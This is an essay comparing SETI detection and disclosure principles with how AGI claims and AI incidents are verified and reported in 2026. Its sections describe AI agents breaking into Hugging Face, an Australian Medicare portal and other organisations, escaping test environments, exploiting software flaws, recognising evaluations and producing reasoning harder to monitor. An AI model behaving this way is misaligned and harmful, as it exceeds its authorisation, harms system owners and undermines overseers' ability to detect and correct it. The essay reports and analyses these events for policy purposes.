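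OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that it scores too high for the test to measure further improvement. Its results table puts Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for Sol, with a footnote about the harness. But the two scores came from different harnesses, as the technology site TNW explains in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. TNW admits that its own launch coverage had repeated the misleading comparison.

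That is still an enormous improvement, and ARC Prize called it a major milestone. But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to deal with. TNW reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5, a rival model from Anthropic, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If a score like 99.9 per cent in a custom harness were proof of AGI, Anthropic had probably built it too.

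### The panel that would have verified AGI

For about six months, OpenAI had an agreement that required outsiders to check any claim like Brockman's. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were supposed to change once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how OpenAI and Microsoft have tried to define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That threshold is workable in a contract, but it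 is a strange test of intelligence.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service would also last until AGI.

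The announcement did not specify the panel's members or criteria. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not have investigated a company that stayed quiet. Still, it was the closest thing AI had to the SETI rule that other investigators must agree before a discoverer announces a detection.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison, The Verge and Directions on Microsoft (2026) all conclude that the clause is dead. Brockman seems to have confirmed this at the Astra briefing. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal.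 Then Declared the Era* quotes him as saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

The full contract is not public, so it may still include some verification process. But if Brockman is right, nobody had a duty to check his statement when he made it. The panel existed to settle what the companies owed each other, and they no longer needed it once they found a simpler way to do that. A verification body meant to serve the public would have to be set up so that the companies it examines cannot negotiate it away.

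### Why AGI is harder to confirm than a signal

The question of what caused BLC1 had a definite answer, which the team eventually found. OpenAI and ARC Prize agree on both scores in the argument about Astra but draw different conclusions, because there is no agreed signature of AGI for the scores to match. A scale like the Rio Scale would not help much, since it rates uncertainty about the cause of a signal, and this disagreement is about what "AGI" means.

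Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, put Brockman's claim to two academics. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He thinks there will probably never be a single test, because the intelligence is supposed to be general. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim, arguing that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it against. She also asked why the threshold should be economic value, as in OpenAI's charter, rather than care or ethical judgement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

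Ability also improves gradually and unevenly. In the Standard harness GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Sol 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent. These are big jumps, but nothing in them marks where AGI would begin. Gains on some tasks can also come with losses on others. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below Sol when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

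Nobody needed permission to check HD 164595, but outsiders can test an AI model only in the form that its developer offers. ARC Prize could run Astra in the adapter but could not see the private reasoning that the adapter preserved. OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it ran the test with the production safeguards off. The version on sale refuses such requests, so an ordinary customer cannot repeat the test. If a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders may not even know it exists. SETI has had little need for a whistleblower channel, but the one Castro proposes would be useful here.

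Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by asking frontier models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Observing a pulsar doesn't change its signal, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in real use, either by performing below its ability or by being more careful than usual.

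This makes some of the most reassuring results difficult to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may be better at spotting this kind of test, and the score alone doesn't show which. Evaluators would normally look for clues in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring.

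### What evaluators can borrow

SETI's practice of deciding beforehand what would count as evidence can also be applied to AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI. It was therefore following a position it had already stated when it refused to call Astra AGI after the model came close to a perfect score. OpenAI has had several definitions to choose from, and at the launch Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans*. That description gives no criterion that a system could fail to meet.

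The criteria have to cover the harness as well as the pass mark. An evaluator who plans to compare a model with people should say in advance how much the model may remember, what tools it may use, and how many attempts count. The number of attempts matters because picking the best of several runs could easily lift a weaker model above the pass mark. The draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, and the published version gave 99.9, a trivial difference. Those are ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may just have switched to the better run. Its footnotes say that it reports the highest score at any effort.

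Even a carefully specified test may be able to rule a candidate out but not confirm it. By ARC Prize's standard, an AGI should solve the games in the Standard harness, so Astra's score of 62.7 per cent counts against it, but a score of 100 would not have proved that it was an AGI. Similarly, pointing a telescope away from its target can expose interference but, as with the SOHO signal in 1997, cannot rule it out. AI evaluators could build up a series of tests that each rule something out, and treat a system that passes all of them as a serious candidate.

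Replication by people without a stake in the result also carries over to AI, provided they can get access. Walsh remarked that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money. OpenAI's own GDPval test is probably its closest match to the charter's definition of AGI, but Tech Trenches could not find an Astra result for it in the launch announcement or in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Only the independent test revealed that Astra had slipped. A low ranking on one set of tasks does not prove that Astra isn't AGI, but a company has little reason to advertise such a result.

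Outsiders also need a reliable record of what the developer claimed. The Declaration asks SETI scientists for tamper-proof records and prompt corrections. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. The published rate at which Astra hallucinated, or made things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel thought the changes were more innocent, since scores often change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would take almost no effort.

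The Astra launch also included a result that worked more like a technosignature than any of the claims about AGI did. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Applying this threshold didn't require anyone to define intelligence first. When OpenAI judged that Astra might reach it, the company slowed the release to add safety testing, and it later limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. But OpenAI both wrote the threshold and officially judged that Astra had crossed it, and an independent panel could usefully make that judgement instead.

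## Who must be told, and how soon

Under Principle 2 of the 2026 Declaration, astronomers who are still checking a candidate signal may choose whether to discuss it. The International Academy of Astronautics expects their institutions to answer reasonable questions promptly and honestly, and wants speculation labelled as such. It also accepts that a team may need to discuss unfinished work to dispel rumours, as Breakthrough Listen might have wanted to do when BLC1 leaked.

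The earlier versions were stricter. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics asked a discoverer to tell the other parties to the declaration first, so that they could point their own telescopes at the source. None of them was supposed to announce anything until they knew whether the evidence was credible. The discoverer also had to inform "relevant national authorities". The 2010 version, in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, left out the national authorities but still had a line against "premature disclosures pending verification".

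The 2026 text omits both that line and the signatories. Garrett and colleagues explain that the drafting group preferred to make the principles a collective responsibility of the field rather than a document for institutions to sign. As a side effect, a discoverer no longer has a list of parties to call before going public.

The Declaration treats authentication of a signal by independent organisations with different instruments as only an ideal. Press accounts make the new rules sound stricter. *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) reports that nobody should announce contact until those checks are complete. The rule also covers announcements of a confirmed detection, so a team could say it had found something odd that it couldn't yet explain, and release the data, without breaking any of the eight principles, provided it worded the statement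 carefully.

### Announcing a candidate early

In *#FoundThem*, Forgan and Scholz (2016) propose that every SETI team publish its criteria for a tentative and a confirmed detection before it starts searching. On finding a candidate, the team would submit a paper, issue a press release and put all its data online at the same time. It would tell people to assume a natural or human cause until someone proved otherwise. It would also have two more statements ready, one for each possible outcome of the checks.

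Forgan and Scholz's argument is mostly about journalists. A reporter who hears about an unconfirmed signal loses little by publishing, because the story will be either the biggest of their career or a mistake that gets attention before the newspaper retracts it. If the news will come out anyway, the team may as well announce it first and supply the context. Forgan and Scholz cite the OPERA experiment, whose physicists announced in 2011 that they had apparently measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. The physicists presented the result as an anomaly that was presumably wrong, published the data so that others could help find the error, and later found it.

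Forgan and Scholz conclude that a well-handled false alarm need not damage a scientist's credibility. OPERA is weak support for this, since two of its leaders resigned in 2012 after a vote of confidence among their colleagues. Their other example, the star KIC 8462852, supports them better. It dimmed in a way that nobody could explain, and the astronomers could not keep quiet because the data were already in a public archive. They said that artificial structures were possible but unlikely, and most of the coverage was sensible.

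Open archives may make permission irrelevant. In *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, Garrett, who led the 2026 update, told Cooper (2026) that the discoverer will probably be someone who notices an anomaly while looking for something else. That person may never have heard of the Declaration and might post the find on social media before anyone else has looked at it.

### What happens after confirmation

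After a confirmed detection, Principle 3 calls for a prompt report to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, but it sets no specific deadline. The discoverers get the chance to make the first public announcement.

They should also submit a formal, peer-reviewed report containing the data, the analysis, the conclusions and any information found in the signal. It goes to a long list of bodies, including the IAA, the International Astronomical Union, COPUOS and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Peer review often takes months, so the announcement would presumably have to come first, although the Declaration does not specify the order.

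The UN Secretary-General has been on the list of people to notify since 1989. The Academy originally based this inclusion on Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, in which states agree to inform the Secretary-General about their activities in space. The treaty is between states, and the 2026 text no longer cites it.

Under Principle 4, scientists archive their analysis methods and computer code along with the data, so that others can repeat the work. The 1989 text called for permanent storage but didn't mention a second copy or code, and a modern detection would rely heavily on code. For example, a search through signals that the software had discarded settled the question of BLC1's origin.

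The 1989 text also described how the frequency protection in Principle 5 might work. The discoverer would notify the ITU, which could use its weekly circular to ask others to minimize transmissions on the signal's frequency. Otherwise, an ordinary transmitter could drown out the signal while observatories were trying to observe it.

The protocols only encourage open-access publication of the verification data, and they call for secure storage "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Garrett went further when he told Cooper that they "commit us to openness", with every dataset and every line of analysis code becoming public after confirmation. He was describing what he expects his colleagues to do, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he also expects the discoverer to be an outsider, who would not have made that commitment.

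### Harassment and faked evidence

Researchers' safety is one of the newer concerns. Under Principle 2, individual scientists may refuse to deal with the media, including social media, as long as they do their best to ensure that their institution provides updates. The institution should look after their safety and protect them from "negative professional repercussions". The International Academy of Astronautics lists the dangers in its press release as harassment, intense media pressure and doxxing (publishing someone's home address or other private details online).

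Forgan and Scholz had raised the same worry ten years earlier, after the Gamergate harassment campaign. They advised researchers to use strong passwords, take personal details off websites, and remember that the public may one day read their e-mails, since many universities are subject to freedom of information laws. The current principle doesn't specify what an institution should do when strangers turn up at an astronomer's house. The Academy has promised separate guidance on safety, which will need this sort of practical detail.

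The other worry is fakes. Tamper-proof records let scientists show that nobody altered the data after the telescope recorded them. They can't expose a signal that was false when it arrived, so a second telescope matters more. They also can't stop a hoaxer with no telescope from posting an invented message. Astronomers can then only reply quickly and point to an archive where the supposed detection does not appear. That reply could look suspicious if they habitually hid candidates, so the fear of fakes is a reason for disclosing candidates early.

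### Publishing the message itself

Turchin argues in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* that astronomers should not publish a message's full content or exact origin, because people might do serious harm by acting on the content. The discussion so far has assumed that openness is harmless.

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, accept that nobody could be certain a complicated message was safe. But they judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read it. They also doubt that secrecy would last. If only one observatory received a message, and only once, its staff might contain it, but if the message kept repeating, amateurs could pick it up. Turchin reports that Shostak of the SETI Institute knows about the risk and does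 not consider it serious.

Secrecy about a signal's origin also makes the signal harder to verify. A second observatory cannot look for it without knowing where to point. Turchin would tell a small group of trustees the location, which might be enough for one confirmation. But most of the world's astronomers would have to take the trustees' word for it, which would cause distrust on a subject with so many conspiracy theories.

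*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) argues, more mildly, that people should take at least some care when they analyse a signal. The 2026 Declaration allows for this, since Principle 5 mentions "precautionary protocols" for protecting the evidence, though it doesn't define them. Principle 3 still calls for the verification report to include any information content. A sensible compromise would be to announce at once that a message exists and give its content to a wider group of specialists before releasing it to everyone.

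When computer security specialists find a software flaw, they warn whoever is at risk and hold back the technical details until there is a fix. AI developers varied a lot in how well they followed this custom in 2026.

### How the AI incidents of 2026 came out

During the year, models from three frontier developers got into computer systems that they had no permission to enter.

| Event | Who noticed | Who heard, and when | Delay |
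|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July; OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July | 3 days from the end of the attack to disclosure, 8 days to the culprit's name |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in August | The agency in charge on 10 September; the public on 23 September | 84 days to the government, 97 to the public |
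| Anthropic's Claude models break into three organisations during tests, from April | Apparently Anthropic | The public, on 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Google's Gemini models get into outside systems during tests, May | Unclear | The public, in September | About 4 months |

Hugging Face, the victim, made the fastest disclosure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how monitoring software that uses AI to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. Staff then used other AI models to work out what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters blocked real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines. By 16 July they had closed the hole, reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account, though they still did not know whose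 AI was responsible.

At that point OpenAI did not know either. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that, according to OpenAI's own presentation, the company contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have some credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

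Three days also understates the delay, because the trouble began long before the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August says that the agents' behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. SETI scientists would call these signs candidates, but nobody followed them up and no outsider knew about them.

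Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. It is the closest thing to independent verification in any of these cases. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The warning signs from May fell outside that period.

Outside access to the records would have been useful from the start, because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's first accounts didn't match. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI described a break-in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers. The companies may have been describing different stages of one attack. If the logs had been in a shared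 archive, in line with Principle 4, someone else could have checked whether they were.

The Medicare case went much more slowly. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending ran into access controls on the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and worked around them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent read public and non-public files and wrote some files of its own to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

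OpenAI learned of this in August, during a review of its agents' activity, which it had started partly because of the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders in July, the Medicare access might still be unknown. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems never detected the access, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

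On 10 September, OpenAI finally disclosed the breach in an e-mail to the public mailbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Services Australia told the national cyber security centre on 15 September and the responsible minister in the following days. The prime minister's office heard over the weekend. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York, after telling Sam Altman of OpenAI that the company had taken "way too long".

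Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes e-mails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra too. A message to a general inbox can easily sit for days with someone who doesn't know how serious it is. The SETI principles at least name the organisations that should be told, and a government could copy that cheaply by publishing one address for AI incidents and having someone monitor it.

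Anthropic's case was different because its disclosure covered several incidents at once. Braddish reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that someone had mistakenly given the model internet access during the tests. Anadolu Agency dated the first of the affected tests to April. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission, and a company may find it easier to own up once a rival has done so.

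### What the law requires

Unlike astronomers, developers of the most capable AI models now have legal duties to report certain incidents, under laws passed before any of the events in the table.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
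| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's deadline is vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific time limits. A developer that has signed the code sends a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

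In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew in August but did not write until 10 September, at least ten days later. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline and the code's five-day deadline, and possibly California's fifteen-day deadline.

But the laws probably did not cover the case. California's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The definition of an incident also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads some health statistics without permission does not come close to meeting the definition, though the Hugging Face attack arguably did. New York's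 amended law follows California's definitions closely, and the EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on serious harm.

I would worry more about when the clock starts.

All three laws start the deadline when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that does not monitor its agents carefully can therefore go for months without any deadline. OpenAI's deadline in the Medicare case would have started running in August, between six and eleven weeks after the agent got in. SETI's Principle 3 has the same weakness, since it applies once the discoverers are convinced, but it matters less there because other astronomers can look at the same sky. Legislators who want earlier reports would also have to require developers to keep logs and search them.

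The choice of recipients is also strange, because none of these laws requires the developer to notify the organisation its model broke into. Under California's law, a report about Medicare would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento, and Services Australia would have heard about it only if that office passed it on. The public would not have heard about it either, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. There is no equivalent of the letter to the UN Secretary-General, though the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents.

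### Why a developer might keep quiet

The SETI rules were written for people who want to announce a discovery. In 1989 The Christian Science Monitor described false alarms as "tempting occasions for premature claims", and an article in Supercluster imagines a discoverer wondering who will play them in the film. The Declaration uses this ambition to encourage checking, by promising the first announcement to whoever does it. If astronomers ignored the principles, they would probably make too many announcements too soon.

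A developer, by contrast, has reasons to keep quiet. Admitting that its model broke into someone else's computers can bring a criminal investigation, lawsuits, angry governments and nervous customers. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward, although its chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet. It is a fair question, but each company that sees a rival prosecuted after a voluntary confession will be more reluctant to report its own incidents.

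A regulator could respond by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself. California's maximum penalty is a million dollars per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, so a developer might reasonably decide that staying silent is cheaper. The law is probably more useful for protecting employees who report serious dangers. Unlike astronomers, who need protection from strangers on the internet, an engineer who finds an embarrassing log file needs protection from their employer.

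Companies sometimes have a legitimate reason to withhold details. When OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it did not name the vulnerable software that its agents had exploited to escape their test environment. If other companies were still running that software, naming it would have helped attackers. Hugging Face had fixed its own vulnerability before it published anything.

That reasoning justifies withholding technical details until the flaw is fixed, but not leaving the victim uninformed, since the victim usually has to fix it. In the weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its e-mail, Services Australia was running a portal without knowing that it needed to repair the access controls, which an AI agent had already got around.

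## The rule against replying before the world is consulted

Principle 7 of the Declaration bars replying to a signal before the world is consulted. Unlike a mistaken announcement, which an astronomer can correct, a radio message cannot be recalled once it is sent. Principle 7 is the only one of the eight principles that prohibits an act, at least for a time, and it depends on a procedure that does not exist yet.

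### What astronomers would be waiting for

Under Principle 7, SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations on whether to answer a confirmed detection and what to say. Until those consultations conclude, "no reply should be sent." The International Academy of Astronautics wants the consultations to go through the UN and other broadly representative international bodies, and leaves the details to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement".

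Until someone writes that agreement, an astronomer can't be sure what complying would involve. Principle 7 doesn't specify who would convene the consultations, who would take part or how they would decide. The discoverers should notify the UN Secretary-General of the detection, but a private academy cannot oblige the Secretary-General to call a meeting. If no government took the matter up, an astronomer who read the rule strictly would have to stay silent for ever, while one who read it less strictly might conclude after a few years that the consultations had failed and the rule had lapsed. It is also unclear whether deadlock would count as an outcome.

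*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) returns to the question that Carl Sagan used as the title of the last chapter of *Cosmos*, "Who Speaks for Earth?" It argues that no individual or single nation can legitimately decide what to do after a detection, and that no existing political institution can decide for everyone. The UN comes closest.

Delaying a reply would usually matter little, because the distances are so great. Universe Today's *Is Anyone Planning for Diplomacy with an Extraterrestrial Civilization?* gives the example of a signal from 1,000 light-years away. Even if humanity answered at once, the senders would hear back 2,000 years after they transmitted, and ten years of debate at the UN would add half a per cent to that. But the same debate would more than double the wait for senders at Proxima Centauri, because the round trip takes less than nine years.

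Even without consultation, scientists might need time to understand a message before replying. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) describes A Sign in Space, an exercise that asked the public to decode a simulated alien message. Thousands of participants extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to find that its image was a diagram of amino acids. A real message might have several coherent readings, and Garrett expects teams to compete to decode it first, with some tempted to act on a provisional reading. Delegates could easily be discussing a reply before the translators agreed on what the message meant.

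### How the wording changed

The Academy has written the rule four times, and the versions differ more than their shared purpose suggests:

| Text | Who should hold back | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 Declaration | Anyone | "Appropriate international consultations" take place |
| 1995 draft | States | Consultations take place; the UN General Assembly considers making the decision |
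| 2010 Declaration | Signatories | They seek the "guidance and consent" of a body such as the UN |
| 2026 Declaration | Anyone, though the principle addresses SETI practitioners | Consultations through the UN and similar bodies reach an outcome |

Under the 1989 rule, a scientist could in theory have replied once the consultations were over, whatever their conclusion. The 2010 version, which Gertz (2016) quotes in full in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, was the only one to mention consent. Signatories promised only to seek it, so, read literally, the rule would have let them ask the UN, be refused, and transmit anyway. The 2026 text improves on the 1989 rule by making people wait for an outcome, but it no longer mentions consent.

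The 1995 draft was supposed to be the missing procedure. Besides giving COPUOS and the General Assembly their roles, the International Academy of Astronautics wanted the consultations open to every interested state and to qualified groups outside government. It also suggested considering a long-term institution to handle the correspondence, since years could pass between messages. The 2026 Declaration promises a separate agreement in almost the same words as the 1989 Declaration, but doesn't mention that the Academy had already drafted one.

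The drafters also found the reply clause the hardest part of the new Declaration to settle. Garrett and colleagues report that their October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version. On 1 August 2025 they offered a less stringent alternative for discussion, and by 25 September they had the present text. Their paper still described the language on replies as under discussion, but the Academy later adopted the text unchanged.

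Only a few dozen specialists shaped the rule about consulting humanity, although that is normal when a professional code is revised. About 15 per cent of the SETI Committee's members commented in the spring of 2025. In August the task group wrote to more than 350 people, including about 25 experts in space law, and received 30 responses. Most of the people who rated the draft as a whole liked it.

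The procedure is still future work. In October 2026 Garrett again listed the question of a reply among the subjects that need supplementary guidance. His colleagues have presented draft guidelines on communicating risk and keeping researchers safe, and he hopes someone will get to the remaining subjects "in due course".

### What the UN did with the papers in 2000

After failing to get any government to propose the subject in the 1990s, the SETI Committee asked COPUOS directly for official recognition of the 1989 Declaration and the 1995 draft. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence Subcommittee 2000 Chairman's Report* (2000) recounts that Jill Tarter addressed COPUOS on 8 June 2000 at the invitation of its chair. The presentation was very well received, and the Czech representative, L. Perek, endorsed the Academy's request.

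COPUOS then agreed that the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs would keep a copy of the Academy's position paper on file (United Nations, *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, 2000, para. 16). The report also records that the subject needed no immediate action but deserved serious consideration in future work (para. 157).

The Academy had hoped the delegates would do more than file its paper. According to the SETI Committee's minutes, Tarter and Ernst Fasan, an Austrian member of the committee, had invited the delegates to help formulate a procedure for dealing with a detection. Filing the paper committed no state to consult anyone, but it gave the Academy a document to cite and a receptive audience, which was progress compared with 1996. The delegates' response was understandable, since they had no signal to discuss and their governments would suffer no harm by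 leaving the matter for later.

### What the Post-Detection Sub-Committee can do

After a confirmed detection, the Academy's Post-Detection Sub-Committee might be the first to consider a reply. Under Principle 6, its role is to assist and advise, and to offer "guidance, interpretation, and discussion of the wider implications". Its members should come from several countries.

Principle 6 does not empower the Sub-Committee to approve a reply, forbid one or convene the consultations that Principle 7 depends on. The Sub-Committee could still be useful, because somebody will have to explain to diplomats how certain the detection is and what a transmission could reveal, and it would be better if the people doing this had already met.

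The International Academy of Astronautics' *Subcommittee on Issues of Policy Concerning Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes an older body whose narrower remit, policy on communicating with aliens, fitted the problem better. It met every year and drew on people with legal, social science or governmental backgrounds. The list of professions in Principle 6 includes two kinds of communication expert but nobody from government. That makes sense for a body that will spend its first week correcting rumours, but the Academy could add a few former diplomats for the work that follows.

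### John Gertz's proposals

John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, has long argued that voluntary principles are not enough. In 2016 he complained that no government recognised the reply rule as law and that Chinese SETI scientists had not pledged to follow it. He wrote that even supporters of METI generally accepted the rule for replies but rejected a similar limit on unprompted messages.

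Gertz also noticed that the Academy's commitment to openness makes the reply rule easier to break. Once astronomers publish a signal's coordinates, anyone with a suitable transmitter knows where to aim. He proposed giving the coordinates only to a handful of approved astronomers, and the message to linguists who didn't know where it came from. A standing committee of scientists and policymakers, reporting to the UN Security Council, would hold the complete data. He conceded that hiding the coordinates would be difficult, because many telescopes would have to help confirm the signal.

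Gertz's more practical idea was to focus on the transmitters. Only a handful of countries have equipment powerful enough to matter, so a treaty among them might be enough if the rest of the world could not agree. National laws could add criminal penalties. Gertz did not expect any astronomer to go to prison, partly because the directors and support staff of a large transmitter would be unlikely to help with a crime. He is probably right, so a law could work even if the coordinates were public.

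Gertz (2023), in *Interstellar Diplomacy*, went further and drafted a treaty of 16 articles. It would govern how states deal with alien intelligence, whether robotic or biological. Every signatory could search for aliens, but only for the benefit of all humankind. Axe, in *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T*, summarises what would follow contact:

- Whoever makes contact reports it to the UN immediately.
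- A UN committee vets every message to the aliens, and the full General Assembly then approves it.
- If the aliens seem hostile, the UN can shut down communication with their home world.
- If they seem friendly, their probe or institution gets the legal rights of a human ambassador.

Signatories would also have to open their SETI, space and astronomy programmes to what Gertz calls "intrusive inspection". Chinese and American scientists could see each other's data as it came in, and inspectors might find a signal that a government was hiding. The Declaration has no such provision and relies on discoverers to come forward.

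The vetting procedure is poorly suited to the kind of contact Gertz considers most likely, which is with a robotic probe already in the solar system. Such a probe might speak a human language and talk in nearly real time. The General Assembly's 193 members could reasonably debate one message to a distant star, but they could not vote on every sentence of a conversation. A workable treaty would need to let a small team talk within limits set by the Assembly and provide a way to recall the team if it exceeded them.

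The experts Axe consulted liked the idea of a treaty but differed about what should go into it. John Traphagan, who studies first contact at the University of Texas, wanted all countries to write it together so that Western powers, particularly the United States, did not take over. Ken Wisian, a geophysicist at the same university, doubted that governments would agree to it. Gertz answered that the world took decades to act on climate change and that a contact treaty might take as long or longer.

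### Who the British public would put in charge

A treaty would establish who has the authority to reply, but people might still not accept the decision as theirs. In *SETI and Democracy* (2020), Peter Hatfield and Leah Trueblood, an astrophysicist and a legal scholar at Oxford, consider what would make such a decision legitimate. They point out that the Academy has never explained what an international consultation would consist of, and they compare four ways of holding one: leaving the matter to scientists, leaving it to politicians, calling a referendum, or asking a citizens' assembly of randomly selected people who resemble the wider population.

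Hatfield and Trueblood commissioned the polling company Survation to survey 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom online from 2 to 5 September 2019. Survation weighted the answers by age, sex, region, income, education and past votes. Respondents imagined that scientists had received an unambiguous message from a distant planet, and chose how humanity should decide on its response. Only 11 per cent chose a citizens' assembly. Hatfield and Trueblood cautiously conclude that the public seems happy for scientists to have a key role.

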